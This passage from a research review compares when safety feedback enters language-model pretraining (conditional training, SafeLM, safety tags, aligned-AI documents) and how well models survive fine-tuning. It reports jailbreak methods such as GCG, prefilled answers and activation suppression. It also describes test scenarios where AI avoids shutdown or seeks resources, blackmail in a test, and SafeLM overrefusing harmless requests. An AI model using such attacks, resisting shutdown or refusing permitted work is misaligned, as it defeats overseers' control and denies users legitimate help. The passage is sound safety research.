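On toxicity, no objective applied late came close to conditional training from the start, though the late scores appear only in charts. The advantage of starting early was least clear on PEP8. According to a chart caption, neither late start matched conditional pretraining on any target, but the claim in the introduction is only of "equal or (sometimes dramatically) better" results, and the discussion of the gap covers just the other two targets. Of the five objectives, those that reduced bad output most also tended to benefit most from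 starting early.

### Adversarial prompts

Korbak and colleagues also used their ten rounds of adversarial prompts to compare early and late conditional training. On personal information, the early model's average score took ten rounds to reach the level that a late model reached after one. The early model was always more robust than the model that started conditional training 90% of the way through pretraining, and usually more robust than the one that started halfway.

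The early model kept its advantage when the prompts were chosen to provoke it. The ratio of ten rounds to one compares the attacker's effort, so it doesn't show that the late model leaked ten times as much. The late models also already leaked more without any attack.

### The missing reinforcement learning runs

According to a footnote, the researchers also tried fine-tuning with reinforcement learning and a KL penalty, which was usually done with PPO. They left these runs out because the results were not competitive with supervised fine-tuning, which here means fine-tuning with the five feedback objectives. The footnote doesn't include the algorithm's name, scores or settings.

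In their forum post, Korbak and colleagues instead say they concentrated on supervised fine-tuning because it allows a more like-for-like comparison. Both reasons can be true, since using the same objective during pretraining and afterwards isolates the effect of the starting point better than switching to another algorithm would. But someone who read only the post would not learn that the reinforcement learning runs had gone badly.

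The experiment therefore shows that early conditional training beat late conditional training and the other late objectives. It has no reported comparison with PPO. The abstract's claim of an advantage over "finetuning with feedback" in general is too broad. Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), limits the claim to supervised fine-tuning.

The unsuccessful runs are also weak evidence against reinforcement learning. PPO is sensitive to its settings, and Lu and colleagues had already used it to make GPT-2-large much less toxic. The two experiments may have differed in how often the model produced toxic text during training. The standard model's average toxicity was 0.0141 without a prompt, so a batch of 128 unprompted samples would contain the equivalent of fewer than two completely toxic texts. At the early conditional model's score of 0.0011,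 it would take about seven batches to get the equivalent of one. If the reinforcement learning runs used unprompted samples, they had few toxic examples to learn from. Lu and colleagues trained on prompts that often drew toxic continuations, so their PPO model had many more.

### More feedback or earlier feedback

The model that had feedback from the start also had twice as much of it as the model that began halfway through training, and ten times as much as the one that began at 90%. Korbak and colleagues conclude in their paper that alignment is "closely tied to the quantity of human feedback". The results fit that explanation, but they also fit the one suggested in their forum post, the Fresh Start Hypothesis that it is easier to learn desirable behaviour than to forget undesirable behaviour.

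The three scores for personal information do little to separate the effect of starting feedback earlier from the effect of labelling more text. If the score falls linearly as the number of labelled tokens rises, the two late runs predict a score of about 0.0012 for a model trained with labels throughout. That is slightly better than the actual 0.0013, so the amount of labelled text would be enough to explain the result. If each doubling of the labelled text instead lowers the score by the same percentage, the prediction is 0.0016, and the earlier start could account for the difference between that and the actual score. The post describes the training curves as resembling a power law, which favors the second calculation, but two points are too few to extrapolate from with any confidence.

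The late runs also used different training settings. For conditional training that began halfway, the appendix lists these values:

| Target | Learning rate, early / late | Batch size, early / late |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.0005 / 0.0005 | 64 / 64 |
| Personal information | 0.0005 / 0.0001 | 64 / 128 |
| PEP8 | 0.0008 / 0.0001 | 64 / 128 |

On personal information, the late model received half as many updates per token as the early model, at one-fifth the learning rate, so it may have changed too little. The researchers chose these settings by training loss, which could favor small updates that preserve the model's existing predictions, even if larger ones would have changed its behaviour more. This can't explain the toxicity result, because both models used the same settings there and the early model still did much better.

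The researchers also restarted the learning-rate schedule for each late run, as is normal practice. A schedule typically lowers the learning rate towards the end of training, so without the restart the last tenth of the text would have had very little effect. The restart probably helped the late models learn from that text, but it means that the early and late runs differ in their learning-rate schedules as well as in when the labels appeared.

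Conditional training had another disadvantage when it started late, because the standard model had never seen the control tokens. The researchers set each new token's embedding (the vector that represents it inside the model) to the average of the existing ones, plus a little noise. Alignment and capabilities still dropped noticeably for the first 100 million tokens, almost a third of the text available to the model that started at 90%. Labels made of ordinary words, like the phrases in Abadal Lloret and colleagues' version of Quark, might have reduced this problem. However, filtering and the other objectives needed no new tokens, and none of them caught up with early conditional training either.

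The late runs were much longer than normal fine-tuning. They took up 50% and 10% of the training budget, compared with 0.1% to 1.6% in two earlier projects, according to another footnote in the paper. On a budget of 3.32 billion tokens, the normal range would be about 3 million to 53 million. If the results depend on the amount of labelled web text, a realistic late stage would do even worse than the ones in the experiment. But developers normally fine-tune on examples chosen to teach a particular behaviour, which can teach much more per token. Here the model was trained on ordinary web text, and for toxicity only about 5% of sentences had the "good" label, or roughly 17 million tokens in the last tenth of training.

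### How to separate timing from quantity

A better experiment would hold the amount of labelled text constant while changing its position. With the same 3.32 billion tokens, it could compare four versions of conditional training:

| Version | First half of training | Second half of training |
|---|---|---|
| Full | All documents labelled | All documents labelled |
| Mixed | Half of the documents labelled | Half of the documents labelled |
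| Late | No labels | All documents labelled |
| Early | All documents labelled | No labels |

Comparing Full with Mixed would show the effect of the number of labelled tokens, since both have labels throughout training. Mixed, Late and Early have the same number of labelled tokens, so differences among them would show the effect of timing. All four would need the control tokens in their vocabulary from the start, the same batch size and several random seeds.

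Runs that compare labels in the first half of training with labels in the second half would also need a constant learning rate. Under a common schedule that follows a cosine curve down to zero, the first half accounts for about 82% of the learning rate summed over all steps. Labels in that half would therefore have more influence just because the updates were larger.

Korbak and colleagues report part of this experiment in their appendix. For toxicity, they trained one model conditionally for the first half of the run and normally for the second, and another in the opposite order. They show the results in a chart but don't discuss them. A poor result for the first model, called Early, would be hard to interpret, because its later training on unlabelled web text may have overwritten what the labels taught it.

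One remedy is to end the training of every version with the same short stage of labelled text. The experiment would then test whether early feedback still helps a model that also receives late feedback, which is closer to the choice that developers face. Researchers could also keep training the Late model until it matches the Full one, and count the extra tokens needed to correct a habit after the model has learned it.

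### A later test of the starting point

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied when safety interventions began while pretraining a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. The interventions, taken from Maini and colleagues' work on safety pretraining, included rewriting harmful passages to explain the danger, adding examples of refusals, and inserting a special tag at random positions in harmful text. They began immediately, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. Until they began, the model trained only on safe text.

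The best starting point depended on how the model generated its answers. With ordinary sampling, starting at 20% or 60% generally gave the safest models, both straight after pretraining and after instruction tuning. Models trained only on safe text throughout were the least safe straight after pretraining. After further fine-tuning on harmless mathematics problems, starting at 20% worked best.

The result changed with SafeBeam, a search method that keeps several possible continuations and discards the half most likely to be followed by the harmful tag. With SafeBeam, starting immediately gave the safest models at all three stages. Sam and colleagues suggest that the model needs a long time to learn to reliably associate the tag with harmful content. Simple classifiers also separated safe from harmful text more accurately when they used the internal activations of models that had started earlier.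 But when the researchers attacked SafeBeam with character strings optimized to defeat each model, the models that had started at 20% or 60% were more robust.

An earlier start in this study also meant more intervention data, which makes the effects of timing and quantity hard to separate. The researchers acknowledge this but point out that more data did not consistently make the models safer, which is evidence against a simple rule that more feedback always helps. The error bars for ordinary sampling seem to reflect variation across repeated generations, not repeated pretraining runs, so some of the differences between starting points could be due to chance.

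The study doesn't test the Fresh Start Hypothesis, because its late-starting models had no harmful behavior to unlearn. In the experiment by Korbak and colleagues, the late-starting models had first imitated everything in their web text. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, since spending half of pretraining imitating insults may be harmful even if spending a fifth of it on clean text before the safety examples begin is not.

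### The case against unlearning later

The main evidence for the Fresh Start Hypothesis comes from earlier research on forgetting, which found that language models tend to retain their training data even while learning a new task, and that larger models retain more. Korbak and colleagues call this evidence circumstantial. They note that fine-tuning with feedback, unlike the training in that research, actively rewards forgetting, and it is unclear whether larger models would still resist forgetting under those conditions.

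Sam and colleagues also cite findings that training after pretraining often affects mainly the first few tokens of a response, and that later fine-tuning on harmless data can undo it. If a model has learned only to begin with a refusal, an attacker who gets past the opening words can recover the old behaviour.

In the replies to the forum post, one reader of Korbak and colleagues described returning to the post after writing about corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to let people correct it. The reader now thought the post more important, having become more worried that goals learned in pretraining might conflict with goals introduced later. The reader put the chance that the post's general ideas would turn out to be necessary for humans to flourish at 1 in 5,000. We can't learn much about such conflicts from a model with 124 million parameters that avoids insults, but the concern is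 a reason to run the experiment on more capable models.

Conditional training is not really a fresh start, because the model still learns to write toxic sentences after the "bad" token. It does avoid a long period in which toxic text is part of the model's default behaviour. Filtering fits the hypothesis better, because the model sees far less of the unwanted text.

### The case for learning first and correcting later

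The most practical argument is about cost. One reader of the post estimated that labelling the whole corpus with a model from the previous generation would add about 10% to the cost of training, and less with a smaller classifier. Another pointed out that fine-tuning is much cheaper than tagging a corpus and training from scratch, and proposed developing the reward model through fine-tuning and using it for pretraining only once it worked well. A co-author replied that developers can reuse the labels across many training runs, whereas reinforcement learning has to score new samples each time.

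That reply addresses the cost of labelling, but not the possibility that developers decide after pretraining that their definition of toxicity was wrong. New labels won't improve the existing model without more training, but fine-tuning lets developers correct it without repeating pretraining.

Feedback after pretraining can also be more efficient. Korbak and colleagues concede that their method would probably need more examples than reinforcement learning from human feedback to produce an assistant like ChatGPT. A reader added that most qualities people care about are hard to detect automatically, so labels for them are scarce. The author replied that a reward model could be trained on human judgements and then used to label the corpus. Collecting those judgements would cost the same as for reinforcement learning, but the reward model would have to score much more text, and its mistakes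 would be in the labels from the start of pretraining.

The strongest evidence for feedback after pretraining comes from Quark, which was applied entirely after pretraining and, by a rough estimate from its results, reduced the share of toxic continuations from GPT-2-large about twentyfold. This shows that a model can change a great deal after learning to imitate the web, at least while it keeps receiving feedback on its own new samples. None of the reported late runs in the timing experiment received such feedback. Quark's results don't establish that it would beat early conditional training, because the scorer, prompts and model size differ from those in the pretraining experiments.

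Li and colleagues' experiment with 4chan posts also supports this position, since exposure to unlabelled toxic text seems to have made later correction more effective. A commenter on the forum post made a related argument, that a model with no knowledge of toxicity would have trouble avoiding it, but later warned that this might rest on a misreading of the paper. This objection applies more to strict filtering than to conditional training.

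Another forum post, *How to Control an LLM's Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)*, builds a broader alignment proposal on conditional pretraining. One commenter on the post noted that a label for misbehaviour could be useful in a secure laboratory, because researchers could use it to produce the behaviour on demand and test other safety methods. Late conditional training would also allow this, so this benefit is a reason to use labels but not to add them early.

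Feedback during pretraining can be combined with feedback afterwards. Korbak compares alignment methods to the layers of a cake, with feedback during pretraining as the base for supervised fine-tuning, prompting and reinforcement learning. The forum post suggests that conditional pretraining could reduce the amount of reinforcement learning needed afterwards. Testing that would require applying PPO to a standard model and a conditionally pretrained one and counting how many samples each needed to reach the same score, an experiment the paper does not report.

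## Whether the pretraining result held in larger models

Korbak and colleagues showed that labels in the pretraining text could make a 124-million-parameter model much less toxic. Researchers have since tested safety measures during pretraining on models with 1 billion to 7 billion parameters, and most found some benefit. But most of them rewrote harmful text or added new text, and the labels they used worked differently from the original "good" and "bad" tokens. Their results are therefore better evidence for safety measures during pretraining in general than for conditional training.

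### Toxicity labels in 2023

In 2023 Google added control tokens for toxicity to a fraction of the pretraining data for PaLM 2, a large model whose size it did not disclose. The same year, Shrimai Prabhumoye and colleagues at Nvidia tried two other kinds of label, the text's toxicity score as a number and a plain sentence stating whether the text was toxic. To get harmless output, a user put the label for nontoxic text before the prompt, as in conditional training.

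Li, Chen and colleagues tested these labels on OLMo-1B and found little effect on RealToxicityPrompts. On ToxiGen, which includes hostile prompts about minority groups, the numerical labels lowered the toxicity score from 41.4 to 22.0 and the sentences lowered it to 19.0. Both kinds of label also made the model slightly worse at predicting ordinary web text, raising its perplexity from about 13 to 15.

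### Tags and rewritten text in SafeLM

Maini and colleagues combined several measures in SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Classifiers gave each web document a harmfulness score from 0 to 5. Another language model rewrote documents with scores of 1 to 3 so that they explained the risks. It turned documents with scores of 4 or 5 into conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and then into educational articles about the ethics involved.

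The recipe also included a tag meaning "potentially unsafe content", inserted at 5% of the positions in harmful text. The tag can appear before, during or after the harmful words, so unlike a "bad" token, it isn't an instruction for what to write next. SafeLM uses the tag in SafeBeam, the search method that discards continuations likely to be followed by it.

Maini and colleagues gave every model the same kind of safety training, then fine-tuned it on harmless mathematics problems. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests afterwards.

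| Pretraining text | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Safest documents only | 43.8% |
| Safest documents and rewritten ones | 33.6% |
| The same with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same with refusals and moral education | 20.0% |
| All of these with the tag | About 8% |

The rewritten and added text accounts for well over half of the total reduction. The last step can't be credited to the tag alone, because the lowest figure appears to include SafeBeam. SafeBeam needs the tag to work, so the models in the other rows could not have used it.

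Maini and colleagues compared a model trained with the full recipe to a standard model that was first trained on the tag during instruction tuning. The standard model complied with about 30% of harmful requests, and they conclude that the tag has to be present during pretraining. However, the standard model also lacked the rewritten documents, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tag's timing. They don't report a model that had the tag but no rewritten text.

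Sam and colleagues trained models of the same size with and without the tag. Starting the safety measures earlier helped a simple classifier separate safe from harmful text using the model's internal activations, but only slightly in models trained without the tag. The improvement was larger with the tag. This suggests that the tag helps a model recognize harmful text, an ability SafeBeam relies on.

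In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) retested SafeLM and confirmed that it kept most of its safety after the mathematics fine-tuning. They also found it much less capable than SmolLM2, a standard model with the same architecture. SafeLM averaged 27.4% on three benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and mathematics, while a safer version of SmolLM2 that they trained averaged 48.2%.

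Most of this gap probably comes from the amount of training, though Shang and colleagues treat it as a likely effect of safety pretraining. SmolLM2 was trained on about 11 trillion tokens, at least ten times as many as SafeLM. When Maini and colleagues gave a standard model and SafeLM similar training, the two had similar benchmark scores. Sam and colleagues also found that starting safety measures early did not lower scores. Their model with safety measures from the beginning averaged 37.2% on seven benchmarks, and the one trained only on safe text averaged 36.1%. The safe-only model did much worse on trivia questions (6.0% against 12.7%), which fits the idea that filtering removes facts along with harmful text.

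### Labels without rewritten text

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, came closer to testing the effect of labels alone. They split documents from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, into segments of about 100 words. A small classifier labelled each segment "safe" or "unsafe", adding the type of harm if it was unsafe, and the researchers inserted the label right after the segment. They also put an end-of-text marker after each "unsafe" label so that the model would learn to stop there. The main models had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens.

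Conditional training puts the label before the text to guide what the model writes, but here the label comes afterwards, so the model learns to check what it has just written. This avoids one weakness of control tokens, since users can't request harmful text by putting a "bad" label in front of a prompt. But someone who controls how the model generates text can still prevent it from writing the labels.

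The researchers compared models that saw these verdicts in both pretraining and post-training with models that saw them only in post-training. The models that saw them in both stages recognized 91.2% of unsafe responses, compared with 80.4% for the others, though they also flagged slightly more safe responses as unsafe. They were more robust to two kinds of attack at every size from 135 million to 4 billion parameters. In one, the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer, such as "Sure, here is". In the other, an algorithm called GCG searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply.

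This is good evidence that labels in pretraining can help without any rewriting. It doesn't show that the labels have to come early, since the models with labels in pretraining were also trained on far more labelled text. Their advantage in recognizing unsafe responses shrank at larger sizes, because models with labels only in post-training improved quickly with size. Li, Tang and colleagues suggest that labelling only the later part of the pretraining text might be enough for large models.

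They also built an artificial world to compare labels with filtering and rewriting. Its training text describes invented links between drugs and their effects. A sentence such as "drug B leads to heart failure" counts as acceptable, because a patient might need to know it. Answering a request for a drug that causes heart failure counts as harmful. A model can work out the harmful answers from the acceptable sentences, even if no harmful answer appears in its training data.

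The table shows how often 135-million-parameter models gave harmful answers, first when an attacker wrote the opening words and then after harmless fine-tuning.

| Treatment of harmful text | Attacker writes the opening | After harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Rewritten | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| Removed, with verdicts added to the rest | 7.6% | 2.2% |

Removing every mention of a dangerous effect brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%, compared with 75.0% with verdicts. The experiment was designed so that a model could infer harmful answers from harmless facts, so it shows that filtering can fail in this way, but not how often it does on real web text. The result also supports combining labels with filtering, since the model with verdicts never saw the harmful answers.

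### Documents about well-behaved AI

The largest of these pretraining experiments used no labels. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (*Alignment Pretraining*, 2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens to test whether reading about AI systems affects how a model behaves when it acts as one. They generated millions of documents, including news stories, research papers and science fiction, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. In one set the AI acts well, for example by accepting a shutdown or passing its developers' goals on to its successor, and in the other it acts badly. Each set made up about 1% of the training text for one model.

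The test had 4,174 multiple-choice questions, each with one aligned action and one misaligned action that offered the AI some advantage, such as more resources or avoiding shutdown. The researchers wrote their documents around the scenarios in 2,671 questions based on articles and interviews, and set aside 1,503 questions based on textbooks. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before any post-training.

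| Pretraining text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text without discussion of AI | 31% | 22% |
| Web text with documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text with documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The article questions are a weak test of general values because the training text contained an average of about 2,800 documents on each question's scenario. On the textbook questions, which matter more, the aligned documents helped just as much and the misaligned ones made no difference.

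The benefit remained after ordinary post-training. After supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained with aligned documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the standard model. This comparison may exaggerate the advantage of pretraining, because the pretraining documents covered the same risks as the test, while the post-training safety data mostly covered misuse and toxic language. Post-training that targeted deception and power-seeking might have closed much of the gap.

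Tice and colleagues also found that the documents did not need to be included from the start. When the documents were added only in a short stage after the rest of pretraining, the model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2% when they were included throughout. The late version used about a tenth as many synthetic tokens. Starting early helped much less here than it did in Korbak and colleagues' experiments with toxicity labels.

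The researchers call the loss of other abilities minimal because average benchmark scores fell by only 2 to 4 points, but some individual scores fell further. With aligned documents throughout pretraining, accuracy fell from 85% to 74% on easy science questions and from 66% to 55% on questions about everyday physical tasks, where guessing would score 50%. Each run took about 20,000 GPU-hours and the researchers could not repeat them, so some of these drops may be ordinary variation between runs.

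### The same text early and late

Korbak and colleagues' models that received feedback early also received more of it, so their experiment could not separate the effect of timing from the effect of amount. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, kept the amount equal. They wrote a constitution, a document of values for an AI assistant, and had a language model add short first-person reflections to about 10% of the pretraining documents. After a passage about fraud, for example, a reflection might explain why the assistant values honesty. Half of the annotated text was harmful and half was harmless.

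One model trained on the reflections throughout pretraining. A second trained on the same documents without the reflections, then on all the reflections in the final stage. The documents appeared again in that stage as context, but the model trained only to predict the reflections. The first two models therefore learned to predict the same tokens in a different order. A third model trained on the reflections both throughout pretraining and in the final stage.

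The early reflections had a clear advantage on questions about values. The table gives the early model's lead over the late one, in percentage points, at the two scales tested.

| Test | 1.7 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 3 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult questions about the constitution | About 7 | 14 |
| Avoiding risky choices in unfamiliar dilemmas | About 4 | 19 |

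At the larger scale, the late model was no better on the dilemmas than a model without reflections. This is stronger evidence for early training than Korbak and colleagues' results, and the only one of these comparisons in which the advantage clearly grew with scale. It is still flawed because the learning rate falls in the final stage of pretraining, so the late reflections probably caused smaller updates even though there were just as many of them. Minder and colleagues also changed model size and training length together, so either could explain why the advantage grew.

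The late model did at least as well on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Both versions resisted them better than models without reflections. Minder and colleagues suggest that recent exposure strengthens refusals, whereas values need more time to develop. Tice and colleagues' result doesn't fit this explanation neatly, because their late documents changed choices in high-stakes scenarios. But those documents closely matched the scenarios in most of the test questions, while Minder and colleagues' dilemmas were unlike anything in the reflections.

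The improvement on dilemmas also required post-training examples that contained reflections in the same style as those in pretraining. When post-training used the original answers from the same public datasets instead, the early model lost most of its advantage.

### Further training and attacks

A model that is safe on release may become unsafe when someone fine-tunes it, even on harmless data. SafeLM's main advantage was its resistance to this, but other methods did not always provide it. Minder and colleagues fine-tuned their finished models on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching material, and the models' compliance with harmful requests in one standard test rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Including reflections from the start of pretraining gave no clear protection against this, though models trained that way kept their lead on questions about values.

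The difference may come from the pretraining text. SafeLM was pretrained on many refusals, whereas Minder and colleagues' standard reflections expressed values but contained no refusals. SafeLM also refused 33.2% of harmless requests in Minder and colleagues' tests, about twice as many as their own models. When they replaced its post-training with their own, it refused only 17.3% of harmless requests but complied with more harmful ones. Some of SafeLM's apparent safety therefore came from its post-training and from refusing too much.

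Minder and colleagues also found an easy way to prevent the damage. When they mixed 3,000 of the original safety examples into the chemistry data, compliance went back to about 2% for every model, including those with ordinary pretraining. A company that controls all fine-tuning of its model can do this routinely, so it has less need for safety that survives fine-tuning without added examples.

The need is greater when a developer releases a model's weights, but the evidence for that case is less encouraging. Li, Tang and colleagues first assumed that the developer controlled fine-tuning. They mixed in about 30 examples from the model's original instruction tuning and made the model begin each answer with a verdict. Without these protections, compliance with harmful requests rose sharply.

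| Fine-tuning data | With the developer's protections | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0% | 20.75% |
| Harmful | 7% | 79.5% |

SafeLM also failed after fine-tuning on harmful data, even though Li, Tang and colleagues had mixed in a few examples from its original instruction tuning. It complied with more than 75% of harmful requests, and with more than 60% when it used SafeBeam.

Deliberate attacks on a finished model had mixed results. Li, Tang and colleagues found that SafeLM was easy to manipulate by writing the start of its answer or using GCG. Sam and colleagues found that the timing of the safety measures made no noticeable difference to GCG attacks under ordinary sampling. Minder and colleagues broke the refusals of all their models by suppressing the internal activity that produces them, which requires access to the weights. The models with reflections lost the most.

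Tice and colleagues report that their models still made better choices after harmless further training. But aligned documents did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated situations.

Shang and colleagues found a way to give existing models some of SafeLM's durability. They had a standard model write its own answers to safety prompts and used SafeLM to correct the model's next-token probabilities at each position. Fine-tuning on mathematics then raised compliance with harmful requests by 5.0 percentage points in the 1.7-billion-parameter model trained this way, compared with 11.6 points after ordinary safety post-training. The method also improved Llama models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. As with Quark, training on the model's own new samples was important.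 Training on SafeLM's answers worked less well.

This complicates the case for early safety training. The improved models learned from the web without special measures and acquired more durable safety afterwards. Someone still had to pretrain SafeLM, but if developers can use a small safe model to train a larger one, they would not need to repeat safety pretraining for every large model.

### Whether toxic text can be useful without a label

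The strongest objection to cleaning the pretraining text comes from Li, Chen and colleagues' experiment with 4chan posts, in which a model trained on more toxic text became easier to detoxify. They explain this with a much smaller experiment. A neural network usually represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so some concepts have to share a direction in its internal space. The researchers trained tiny networks with four dimensions on 12 patterns and varied how often some of the patterns appeared. The rarer a pattern was, the more it overlapped with others.

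If toxicity is rare in the training text, the model may represent it along a direction that overlaps with those of harmless concepts. Steering the model away from toxicity would then damage other abilities. More toxic examples should give toxicity a more distinct direction, which makes it easier to suppress.

The steering results fit this explanation. The next table compares a weakly steered model whose training text included 10% 4chan posts with a strongly steered model trained on clean text.

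| Model | ToxiGen toxicity | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|
| 10% 4chan, weak steering | 16.3 | About 14 |
| Clean text, strong steering | 19.8 | About 18 |

The model trained with 4chan posts was less toxic and better at predicting ordinary text. Strong steering gave the lowest toxicity scores, down to 2.6, but made the model considerably worse at predicting text, raising its perplexity to about 25. The 4chan posts helped supervised fine-tuning much less than they helped DPO. On RealToxicityPrompts, the toxicity score after supervised fine-tuning was 25.8 with 10% 4chan text and 28.0 without any.

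The evidence on jailbreaks is weaker. With strong steering, GCG succeeded on 38.5% of 200 harmful prompts against the 4chan model and on 46% against the clean one. A gap at least that large would occur about one time in eight if the two models were equally vulnerable. Without steering, GCG succeeded at least 80% of the time against both.

Tice and colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger model. Documents about misaligned AI made their base model slightly worse, but after post-training it chose the misaligned action less often than the model trained on ordinary web text. This happened only when the documents were spread throughout pretraining. Some of the models given the documents late in training were still worse after post-training, so bad examples may be easier to correct if the model does not learn them last.

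These findings conflict with the Fresh Start Hypothesis. If bad habits are hard to unlearn, early exposure to 4chan or to stories of treacherous AI should have made later correction harder. But the findings support the idea behind conditional training that a model can benefit from bad text. The two approaches differ in what the model does by default. Training on unlabelled 4chan posts raised the base model's ToxiGen score from 41.4 to 49.5, so the developer has to correct the model afterwards. Conditional training also keeps the toxic text, but teaches the model to write it after a different token.

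Adding toxic text and labelling it might work better than either method alone. Li, Chen and colleagues argue that adding toxic text is simpler than labelling and gives better results, but they did not label the 4chan posts they added. Training a model on the same posts with labels would test whether it can keep the clearer concept of toxicity without being toxic by default. One of Minder and colleagues' smaller experiments suggests that learning to predict bad text has some value even when a comment accompanies it. When their model trained on the reflections but not on the harmful documents, it followed the constitution hardly better than a model without reflections.

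Developers rarely need to add toxic text to get this benefit. In Minder and colleagues' corpus, a classifier rated 5.5% of the tokens as harmful. Developers usually have to decide whether to remove such text, label it or leave it alone.

For specialized knowledge, removing the material from the training data still looks best, and its advantage grows with model size. Rathi and Radford estimate that their largest model, trained with medical words hidden, would need about 7,000 times as much computation to reach the same medical ability as a model trained with them.

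### What developers disclose

Google still uses some form of conditional pretraining. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists "conditional pre-training" among the model's safety measures, alongside dataset filtering, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The card does not explain what the conditions are or how much of the text has them. It reports safety results only for the finished model, so the effect of conditional pretraining can't be separated from that of the other measures, and it still names jailbreaks as one of the main risks. The card shows that Google considered the idea worth using in a frontier model, but not that the original result holds at that size.

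In *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic describes training on text like the documents that Tice and colleagues used. It reports that documents about Claude's constitution and fictional stories about admirable AI systems improved alignment, even though they looked nothing like the tests. Training on prompts that closely resembled a test reduced blackmail in that test without improving a broader alignment assessment. Anthropic also found that demonstrations of good behaviour were often insufficient, and that teaching the model to explain why some actions are better worked best. It presents these changes as part of its alignment training, so they are not evidence that Anthropic labels or rewrites its pretraining text.
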